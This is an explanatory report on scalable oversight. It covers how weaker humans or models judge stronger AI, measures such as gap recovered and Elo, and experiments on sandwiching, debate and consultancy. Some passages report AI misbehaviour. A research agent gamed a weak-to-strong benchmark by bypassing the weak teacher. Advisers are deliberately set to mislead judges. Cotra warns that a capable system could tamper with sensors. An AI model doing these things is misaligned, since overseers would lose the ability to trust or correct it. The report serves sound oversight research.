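# Scalable oversight across large gaps in ability: can explanation keep the loss of performance small?

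## What is the problem, and how is performance loss measured?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let a person or a weaker AI model supervise an AI system that is better at the task. A patient faces a similar problem when she must choose between surgery and a long course of drugs, and a specialist who knows far more about both recommends surgery. She cannot redo the specialist's thinking, but she can ask for the reasons, ask what would count against them, notice when two of them conflict, and get a second opinion before she decides. The quality of her decision depends on how much of the specialist's knowledge she understood and on whether she would have caught a bad recommendation.

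The same problem arises when the specialist is a language model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes a model that has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal of research that is outdated or wrong and many uninformed social media posts. The question is whether a group of people with no medical training could get only sound advice from it, without a doctor or a textbook to check against. They have much less to rely on than a specialist's patient, who has licensing boards, the specialist's record and other specialists of about the same skill. Software raises the same problem. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reader could reliably tell whether that code does what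 the user wanted or is safe to run.

The phrase "scalable oversight" has shifted in meaning. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of training AI systems well with limited human oversight, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes. Bowman and colleagues use it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Hiring more reviewers relieves a shortage of attention, but it doesn't help when no available reviewer can follow the work. This report addresses that second, harder problem.

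The *overseer* is the person or weaker model that must judge the advice or output of a more able AI, the *system*, or make a decision based on it. The *capability gap* is the difference in their ability at the task. This may be a difference in skill or only in information, as when the system has read a document that the overseer has not. A *protocol* is the fixed procedure that the two follow before the overseer decides. In *consultancy*, one system argues for one answer before a judge, who can usually question it. In *debate*, two systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, who then picks a side. *Scalable oversight* is supervision that stays reliable as the system becomes more able than its overseer.

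The overseer's verdict may settle a single decision, as the patient's does. Developers may also use it as a training signal, rewarding the system for whatever the overseer approves. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines a scalable oversight protocol by this second use. The overseer's mistakes do more harm in training, because the system learns from them.

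These protocols are still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using them in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that debate and related methods might not scale to superhuman systems.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

The hope that a weaker party can supervise a stronger one rests on the fact that recognising a good solution often takes less skill than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes this an explicit assumption of its research programme, but only for "many tasks". Sudoku is the standard example. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a solution only requires looking along nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes for a repeated digit.

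Many tasks lack this property. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum more or less means doing the addition again. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a population.

The difficulty of oversight also depends on what the overseer has to confirm. If someone points to a particular security hole in a program, a competent programmer can usually verify it quickly. Verifying that the program has no holes is harder, because the checker has to rule out every hole an attacker could use. This is one reason to bring in a rival system to look for holes.

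Leike and colleagues noted an exception that matters more here than long addition. The answer to a yes-or-no question is too short to contain anything to inspect. A patient who is told only "yes, operate" can check the advice only by working out for herself whether to operate. They proposed asking for an explanation too, arguing that evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That is plausible for a good teacher and a bright student. It is much less clear whether it holds when the explainer is far more able than the reader or has some reason to mislead, and most of the experiments on scalable oversight bear on this question.

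### An answer, a proof and an explanation

How much the overseer can check depends on what the system provides. Suppose the system is asked whether 8,051 is a prime number and replies "no". Given only this bare *answer*, the overseer must either trust it or look for divisors.

Suppose the system adds that 8,051 = 83 × 97. The overseer now has a proof that she can check by multiplying the two numbers on a calculator. The check is valid no matter who supplied the proof or why.

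Or the system might point out that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares always factors, here into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This is an *explanation*, something meant to be understood. The reader sees where the factors came from and can now factor 9,991, which is 100² − 3², on her own.

In this small case the explanation happens to contain the proof, but in larger cases the two are separate. A formal proof written for a proof-checking program may run to thousands of lines that no human reads, but *LLM verification* (2025) rightly lists the soundness of a formalised proof, along with a sudoku solution, among the things that are easy to verify. The overseer learns that the theorem is true, but perhaps not why. Her one remaining job is to check that the formal statement matches the question she meant to ask.

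In medicine, no program can certify that surgery is the better choice for a particular patient, because that depends on evidence from trials, her circumstances and which risks she minds most. The specialist therefore gives reasons, which the patient can check only as well as she understands them. A fluent false explanation may convince her, whereas multiplying the factors would expose a false factorisation. Researchers use *legibility* to mean how easily a weaker reader can follow and check a piece of work. The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a system loses when developers train it to produce checkable work.

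### Performance loss and gap recovered

Suppose that users answering a set of questions alone get 50% right, that experts get 90%, and that the same users get 86% when they work with a system under some protocol. *Performance loss* is how far the overseen decisions fall short of a stated reference. Against the expert it is 90 − 86 = 4 points. *Gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the unaided overseer and the reference that the protocol closes:

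gap recovered = (with protocol − unaided) / (reference − unaided) = (86 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 90%

Neither figure can be interpreted without knowing the reference. If the system improves until it gets 99% right by itself while the users stay at 86%, their loss against the expert is still 4 points, but their loss against the system grows to 13 points. Measured against the system, the gap recovered is then 36/49, or about 73%, although the users perform no worse than before. Comparing the users with the expert shows whether a layperson with the system can stand in for an expert, while comparing them with the system shows how much of its ability goes unused because a weaker party has the final word.

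Users can easily bring that second loss down to zero by accepting everything the system recommends without checking it. Such *deference* would score 99% here, but it would involve no oversight.

Burns and colleagues introduced the ratio, which they called "performance gap recovered", to measure how well a trained model had learned. They trained a strong model on labels from a weak model and placed the result on a scale from 0 (no better than the weak model) to 1 (as good as the same strong model trained on correct labels). When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. In a study with human overseers, the same formula instead measures how well people decide with help.

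The share of a performance gap that oversight recovers depends on the ceiling used to measure it, so the ceiling should be checked before the percentage is trusted. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about a story they could not see. They got 60% right alone and 88% after a debate between two models that had the text. In earlier work, people with access to the text had scored 89% on such questions. Measured against that ceiling, the judges recovered 28 of 29 points, or 97% of the gap. But Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, so they expected experts to score higher than 89%. With a ceiling of 100%, the same judges recovered 28 of 40 points, or 70%.

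The ratio is also unreliable when the ceiling is close to the floor. In one pair of models in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the weak model solved 11.6% of a set of school mathematics problems and the ceiling model solved 12.6%, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is a tenth of the gap. On a test of commonsense reasoning, the weak model in the same pair scored higher than the ceiling model, 89.4% to 89.1%, which makes the ratio meaningless.

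An overseer can have high accuracy without catching a single error. If 90% of a system's answers are correct, an overseer who approves every answer is right 90% of the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore score their judges by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The F1 score for each class combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies. The overseer who approves everything gets about 0.95 on the correct answers and 0 on the incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.47. Elasky and colleagues add that approving a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds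 a reward.

A method that scores near 1 may also do much worse on other models and tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine research agents built on Anthropic's model Claude try to raise the share of the gap recovered for one pair of small models. The agents reached 0.97 on judging chat replies within five days. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after tuning four known methods by hand for a week. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and a trial on a much larger production model gave no statistically significant gain. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model choose that answer every time, which bypassed the weak teacher. The researchers disqualified the entry, but they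 could tell it was invalid only by looking at the method.

All of these measures require somebody to know the right answers. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that nobody will have those answers for superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate. Current experiments therefore use tasks that someone can still grade. In *sandwiching*, for example, researchers test a protocol on non-experts, and experts can grade the results afterwards.

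### The size of the capability gap

Chess players have a scale for differences in ability, and research on oversight has borrowed it. An *Elo rating* is a number for each player, fitted to past results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the outcome of a game. If the stronger side leads by D points, then

expected score of the weaker side = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. At a gap of 200 points this gives 1/(1 + 3.16), or about 24%. At 400 points it gives 1/11, about 9%, which is to say odds of ten to one. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again, so that at 800 the weaker side can expect about 1%. Only differences count, and only between players whose ratings come from the same pool of games.

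Khan and colleagues used the formula to rate debaters by how often a judge sided with them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight itself as a game, which the overseer wins by stopping the system and loses if the system gets past. They rate a model's skill at each game separately from its general ability, because a gain in general ability may improve its play a lot in one game and hardly at all in another. A 400-point gap in general ability therefore does not mean that the overseer will succeed 9% of the time.

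In chess, the formula covers only games in which the weaker player has no help. A club player rated 400 points below a master should expect to score about one point in eleven games against him. If the master instead advises her and shows her that a quiet bishop move wins a rook three moves later, she can follow the line and check that it works. But if the benefit of a move appears only fifteen moves later, she may hear the whole explanation and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

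## What would near-expert decisions by a weak user show?

Suppose that a real trial turned out like the imaginary one above: users who get 50% right alone get 86% with the system's explanations, close to the experts' 90%. It is tempting to conclude that people could use the same protocol to supervise systems far more able than the one in the trial. But the score of 86% establishes only that these users decided nearly as well as experts on these questions. The conclusion needs four further premises:

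- The improvement came from what the system told the users, and not from things they already knew.
- The explanations helped the users tell good advice from bad, and did more than make them readier to accept whatever the system recommended.
- The users would have done about as well if the system had been trying to mislead them.
- The protocol would keep working as the capability gap grew, even on tasks where no expert could grade the result.

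Without the premise about larger gaps in ability, the result matters mainly as a way to save experts' time, because an expert who can grade the user's decisions could make them instead.

### Sandwiching

The design of such trials comes from Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Like Bowman and colleagues after her, she started from medical advice. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably contained enough medical knowledge to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it produced whatever a random internet user might have written. To learn how people can get the best work out of a model that has more knowledge than they do, Cotra proposed practising on tasks where the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less able group must find a way to reproduce the more able group's judgements.

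In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a model to write short programs, using their own demonstrations and feedback. People who cannot code then try to match the result with a process of their own. In another, the model translates between English and French, and its overseers are fluent in one language and barely know the other. Cotra expected the less able group to need several kinds of help, including simpler explanations from the model that connect to things they understand.

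Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure in 2022. Non-experts work with the model by any method they like, but without any input from the experts, including existing written material. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task reliably. The experts examine its behaviour only after that, comparing it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. The researchers revise the method and repeat the cycle until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. They want a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without correction from experts, on many tasks and with increasingly able models.

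An accuracy score measures only part of that aim, because the non-experts also have to know when to stop, which means being confident for good reasons before anybody has graded their work. Bowman and colleagues made this easier in their trial by showing participants the right answer after every question, and they concede that this removed one of the main difficulties. They also used existing answer keys in place of experts, and let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. Even a full success, they write, would only suggest, "at least in some important ways", that the techniques are ready for systems beyond human ability.

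Some later trials under the same name test something else. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to people who want a website but cannot write a professional specification for one. The system asks the user a long series of small multiple-choice questions and writes the specification from the answers. In the main tests, one language model played the user and another graded the specification against a list of requirements. With GPT-5 as the writer, the specification met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after free conversation. Zhou and colleagues call such specifications expert-level, though a third of the requirements were missing. The simulated user also answered from a full description of the intended website. The trial therefore tested how well a system can draw out what a user wants, and it has little bearing on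 whether the user would notice bad advice.

### Other ways to reach 86%

A user who knows some of the answers and accepts the system's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone. Suppose she is certain, and right, about 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the others, so alone she gets 30 + 35 = 65%. The system gets 80%, both on the questions she knows and on the rest. Together they get 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 86%, without her evaluating any explanations. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that a strategy like this explains part of the gain on factual questions in the 2022 trial. The benefit shrinks as systems improve. With a system that gets 99%, the pair gets 99.3%, so her knowledge adds 0.3 points instead of 6.

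The user may also have simply deferred to the system. If the system gets 92% by itself, she also gets 92%, six points more than the careful user and two more than the expert. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this arrangement OpenTrust. They point out that, with current models, it would beat any protocol with a weak judge and a strong system. On a sample of school mathematics problems, they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for, and it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time.

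Blind following may be perfectly sensible for a single decision. The trouble is that accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from judgement. On questions with two possible answers,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of the system's advice that is right, a is how often the user accepts right advice, and r is how often she rejects wrong advice. Now let the experimenters instruct the system to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. In the other half it is still right 92% of the time, so p falls from 92% to 46%, and the blind follower falls with it. The table adds three imaginary users who all score 86% with the honest system.

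| User | Accepts right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Score with honest system | Score when it misleads in half the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows blindly | 100% | 0% | 92% | 46% |
| Doubts only good advice | 93.5% | 0% | 86% | 43% |
| Catches some errors | 90% | 40% | 86% | 63% |
| Judges good and bad advice equally well | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The user who doubts only good advice is an extreme case, but she never catches an error and still scores 86% with an honest system, the same as the user who catches 86% of errors. That score therefore implies little about a user's ability to catch errors. The calculation assumes that users reject deliberate falsehoods as often as honest mistakes. A system that deliberately argues for a wrong answer is probably harder to resist, so real scores in the last column would tend to be lower.

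### The controls a convincing test needs

Researchers can account for prior knowledge by recording what each user believes before the system says anything. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They arranged for about half the judges to start with the right general belief about a topic and half with the wrong one, so they could count how many the protocol corrected and how many it led astray. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% before the conversation to 49% after it. If the judges had started at 30%, the same 49% would have been a large improvement. The results also depend on who counts as weak. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants because these two outscored the model without any help, and they acknowledge that this made it harder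 to see cases where the model's help was useless.

The test also needs a *pure-deference baseline*, the system's own score on the same questions. This baseline is easy to compute but surprisingly hard to beat. Participants in one of the studies by Recchia and colleagues got 71% right after talking to a model that got 75% right alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a similar result for CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' output. CriticGPT improved people's performance, but the person and the model together did no better than the model alone. A protocol that falls short of this baseline may still be worth having if its users catch the errors that matter, but the researchers have to show that they do.

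Testing this requires giving some users a misleading adviser. Consultancy experiments usually do so by assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A judge can understand every sentence of such an adviser's explanation and still miss the passage that would have changed her mind.

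An adviser that is wrong half the time is also unrealistic, and the judge may be unusually wary of it. Recchia and colleagues wanted to study people with good reason to trust a system, so they told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In their first study, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. A good test would include both kinds of adviser. Even then, a model that lies on instruction may be a poor stand-in for one that deceives skilfully for its own ends. Many participants who overruled the model in that study had caught it contradicting itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that a competent deceiver would not contradict itself.

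Another group of users should get the system's advice without the explanation. If users who see only the recommended answer score 84% and those who also read the explanation score 86%, the explanation accounts for 2 of the 36 points gained. The researchers should report this comparison separately for right and wrong advice, because an explanation can make people more likely to accept both. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments of this kind on people checking facts in a chatbot's answers. The experiments varied whether an AI assistant showed its search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. People relied on the assistant too much when it gave its explanation, verdict and confidence. In the cases where the assistant was least sure, showing only search results and evidence helped people when it was right and did no harm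 when it was wrong. So the parts of an explanation that let people check a claim may differ from the parts that persuade them.

This test measures the loss at only one gap in ability, so researchers have to repeat it at several gaps to learn how the loss scales. Suppose the loss under a protocol is 4 percentage points of accuracy when the system is 200 Elo points stronger than the user. If the loss is 5 points at a gap of 400 and 6 at a gap of 600, a small loss at 800 becomes plausible. If it is 9 and 20 instead, the small loss at 200 did not predict the losses at larger gaps. The gap can widen because the users are weaker or because the system is stronger, and these may not be equivalent. A novice advised by a modest system may lack only vocabulary, while an expert advised by a very strong one may meet ideas that no person has had before.

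### Measuring the reward for truth

The controls so far concern the quality of the user's decisions. When developers train a system on those decisions, it also matters what behaviour they reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure this directly. Researchers run the protocol twice on the same two-option question. In one run the system argues for the true answer, and afterwards the judge gives that answer a probability p(true). In the other run the same system argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability p(false). The *agent score difference* is

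ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add to 1, because they come from separate conversations. A positive score means that a system trained to be believed would do better by telling the truth. A judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 in both runs, so the arrangement that got 92% on accuracy scores 0 here.

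The measure can also favour a judge who does not listen. If she starts out 60% sure of the right answer and never changes her mind, the system earns log 0.6 for arguing the truth and log 0.4 for arguing the falsehood. The difference is about 0.41, higher than the 0.29 of the judge who listened. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found something like this in a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, where the judge was GPT-4o mini, a small language model. They used a version of the score based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. The judge scored 1.24 when it answered alone and between 0.28 and 0.37 when it could question a single adviser. It scored 1.23 when it read one argument without conversation, so they suspect that the exchange made this judge easier to manipulate. Debate scored highest, at 1.37 to 1.42.

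These figures describe incentives, and a protocol can have good incentives while making poor use of the system. The judge who never listens learns nothing from a more able adviser. She scored well here partly because the problems were easy for her, since 1.24 works out to an average confidence of about 81% in the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore report the expected quality of the judge's verdicts alongside the difference. They also recommend looking at the worst cases, because an average can hide a rare case in which lying is highly rewarded. Like performance loss, the measure works only where the researchers know the right answers.

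### A matter of degree, or a break?

That dependence on known answers would matter less if people could always work out the truth with enough effort. Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that this case is the more important one in practice. Early powerful systems may not be much smarter than people, and a person with enough time could understand almost any one of their actions. But the systems will do too much for anyone to spend that time on each one.

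Suppose a coding system submits 300 changes a week and its reviewers have 100 hours in total, or 20 minutes per change. If a hidden security flaw takes ten hours to find, they will miss it, even though any of them could find it with enough time. A protocol that lets them find it in 15 minutes solves the problem without requiring anyone to understand something beyond human ability. On this view, oversight is a trade-off between the quality of decisions and the time they take, and near-expert decisions in a fraction of an expert's time provide most of what one wants. The researchers also have time to grade a few cases properly themselves, so they can keep checking whether the protocol still works.

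Shlegeris accepts that the distinction disappears when actions are subtle enough. If assessing one action would take more than a project's whole budget, it doesn't matter whether people could have understood it eventually. A commenter on his post also raises the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can locate.

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, expects a more fundamental change when systems become smarter than the people overseeing them. If a person can read a record of what a system did and see what went wrong, she can fix it and check again. But a smarter system's work may be too complex for her to understand and its faults too subtle for her to catch. She then has no true answers to learn from and can't keep finding and fixing faults. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, judged in November 2025 that this had not yet happened. Reviewers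 sometimes needed a model's help with long records, but only because there was so much to read. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike likewise described alignment work as still being "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the change could come when AI agents do alignment research, because their solutions may rest on arguments that humans cannot evaluate.

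So Hubinger and Shlegeris largely agree that the present difficulty is cost, but differ over which difficulty deserves more attention next. Cotra offers a reason to doubt that oversight will suddenly fail. If the same aids have worked in several domains and for people of different abilities, and no expert knowledge went into them, she sees no particular reason for them to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This seems right as far as it goes, since the user and the system interact in the same way whether or not an expert exists who could grade them. But without such an expert, nobody would notice if the protocol failed.

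But her argument covers only one small step, and many small steps add up. Suppose each step triples the time a person needs to check a piece of work, starting from ten minutes. The check takes about 40 hours after five steps and some five years of full-time work after ten. No single step marked a break, yet the work has become impossible to check in practice. An overseer who runs out of time at least knows that she has not finished. She is worse off if she follows a fluent explanation to the end and wrongly believes that she understood it, because then she has no reason to look further.

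Cotra suggests ways to test a protocol when the model is more capable than the best human. For a model that forecasts share prices, researchers could give the same aids to ordinary people and to top analysts, train one model on each group's feedback, and see whether the two models behave alike. They could also compare these models with one trained on actual prices over the following year. Similar behavior from the first two models would be reassuring, but it could also mean that both groups had fallen for the same bad arguments. Training on actual prices avoids that problem, but this method only works for questions whose answers become known later. Cotra expects even this to fail eventually, since a sufficiently able system could tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to learn how things turned out.

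## Do explanations bring people advised by AI close to expert level?

Bowman and colleagues first tested Cotra's proposal in 2022. Non-experts tried to get reliable answers from an unreliable AI assistant just by talking to it. They did far better with the assistant than alone, and better than the assistant did by itself, but remained well below expert level. Later experiments have mostly been less encouraging, and they give some idea of when explanations help.

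### The 2022 experiment

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions, with four options per question. The MMLU questions come from practice exams for school, university and professional students, and many need specialist knowledge. The QuALITY questions are about stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants had five minutes with each story, so they had to rely on the assistant, which had the full text in its input.

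The researchers excluded the two people who outscored the model, which left four participants for each set. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could ask it anything and restart the conversation if they suspected it had confidently stated something false. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
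| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the assistant, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The experts' scores come from earlier publications, and the MMLU figure is a guess at what a committee of specialists would get. Against these scores, the performance loss for one person with the assistant was 14.6 points on MMLU and 16.7 on QuALITY. Talking with the assistant closed 55% of the gap between an unaided person and the experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. Combining four people's votes helped most on QuALITY, where four people with the assistant closed 83% of the gap between four unaided people and the experts, compared with 50% on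 MMLU.

According to their notes, participants learned on MMLU to trust the assistant on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it whether each of the four options was true or false, in a fresh conversation each time, and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story that contained the answer, or searched the story for an unusual term from the assistant's reply, such as "radium gun". This let them check the answer against the text, but they had no such text for MMLU.

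Participants' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. On MMLU, the assistant raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest level possible, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to dispute them. Bowman and colleagues therefore considered the method too weak for high-stakes decisions.

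### Did the participants evaluate the assistant?

The participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant on the rest. The MMLU scores fit this strategy well. Suppose a participant working alone knows some of the answers and guesses the others, getting a quarter of her guesses right. To score 57.2%, she must know about 43% of the answers. If she copies the assistant on the other 57% of the questions, and it gets 57.2% of those right, her score is 43 + 33 = 76%. The participants scored 75.4%, so they could have done this well without ever noticing an error by the assistant.

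This rough calculation assumes that she can tell which answers she knows, and that the assistant does no worse on the questions she finds hard. For QuALITY it gives 72%, about five points less than the participants scored.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of the strategy in the original transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best on the questions where they sent none. The difference was larger in a replication with a stronger model, with 3.6 messages before right answers and 5.8 before wrong ones. This is the opposite of what one might expect if participants had been exposing the assistant's errors by questioning it. The researchers found no such pattern on QuALITY, where prior knowledge would have been little use because the stories were unfamiliar.

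The evidence is only suggestive, because people probably talk longer about hard questions and would get more of those wrong even if the conversations helped. So the reanalysis doesn't show that the participants failed to evaluate the assistant's claims, but it does give another plausible explanation for the gain on MMLU. If that explanation is right, the gain offers little hope for oversight, because the strategy helps less as systems improve.

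### People with a usually reliable adviser

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which prior knowledge could help only a little. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that very few people speak. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after an open conversation with GPT-3.5. The researchers taught them the questioning techniques that had seemed to work in 2022. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that the model scored when asked directly. In the 2022 experiment, people working with a model had scored higher than the model alone.

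The participants showed some judgement, though they moved towards the model's wrong answers too. On average, the odds they gave to its answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. In 72 cases, a participant chose the right answer although the model had given the wrong one when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had supported the right answer after all. In another 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself or had worked out the answer by combining several of its replies.

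Half the participants had also read a short argument for each answer before the conversation began. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The overall difference could easily be due to chance, but in an exploratory analysis these participants did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong. Seeing the case for the other answer may have made them less inclined to follow the model.

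The second experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they estimated the probability of each possible answer, read a reasoned answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer.

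The list did not help. Those with it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. The quality of the list may be one reason. For the 12 questions that the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Following the others used up part of the 20 minutes.

Ten people did the research without any AI, and they also averaged 73%. The group is too small for a firm comparison, but its scores varied far more than those of the advised participants. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with an adviser, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The advised participants clustered around 74%, roughly as expected if most of them largely followed a model that was right 75% of the time. Seeing the model's answer may have helped the weaker researchers avoid bad mistakes but stopped the better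 ones from finding its errors.

On average, participants were even more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits what one already believes. Many participants treated a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One who had become more confident in a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The bias remained in a later wave of the experiment, when the researchers paid $15 for each right answer.

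It can be reasonable to become more confident in a claim after searching for evidence against it and finding none, but only if the search would probably have found such evidence were the claim false. A layperson who spends 20 minutes reading about hearsay may come across the rule that makes the model's answer wrong and not see that it applies. She then feels that she has checked the answer, even though her failure to find an objection is weak evidence that none exists.

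Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol had beaten people who simply consulted a leading model about its preferred answer. Their own experiments tested only simple protocols, with models from 2023. A better adviser would raise the scores of people who follow its advice, but would not by itself make them better at catching its remaining errors.

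### When does a pair beat its better member?

A person and an AI achieve *complementary performance* when they do better together than either does alone. The 2022 participants achieved it, but most pairs do not. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the pairs did worse than their better member. They tended to lose performance on tasks that required a decision and to gain it on tasks that required creating something, such as a text.

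The outcome also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The pairs usually beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is bad news for scalable oversight, which concerns the second case. A person who is weaker at the task may reject right advice more often than she corrects wrong advice. The average may be out of date, though, because Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

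Feedback may account for some of the differences between experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in this collection. Human–AI pairs tended to beat their better member when the AI explained its advice and participants then learned whether their answers were right, but tended to do worse with explanations and no feedback. People could learn from feedback which kinds of explanation to trust. This would fit the 2022 experiment, where participants saw the right answer after every question and learned to distrust the assistant's arithmetic.

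The reanalysis compares experiments that differed in many other ways, so it cannot show that feedback caused the improvement. Even if feedback did cause it, the finding would be of limited use for overseeing a system on questions nobody can answer, because nobody could give the feedback. People could practise on questions with known answers, but what they learned might not carry over if, for example, they learned to distrust the system's arithmetic and it then made other kinds of mistakes.

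### What an explanation adds to the advice

Many early studies that seemed to show explanations improving people's decisions used an AI that was much better than the participants. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% with an AI that explained itself, while the AI alone got 87% right. The explanations may have helped only by leading participants to agree with the AI more often.

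Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer for the reviews, and arguments of one or two sentences written by a person for the logic questions.

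Advice helped on all three tasks, but explanations added no measurable benefit. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when the AI showed only its answer and confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. Better explanations, in which one of the researchers selected the highlighted phrases by hand, helped no more than those with phrases picked by software.

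Explanations had two opposite effects that the averages don't show. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted its answer more often in both cases. On the book reviews, people with explanations did better even when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned from this to rely on it less.

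The study also tested an explanation that depended on the AI's confidence. When the AI was unsure, the explanation also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer. Participants agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

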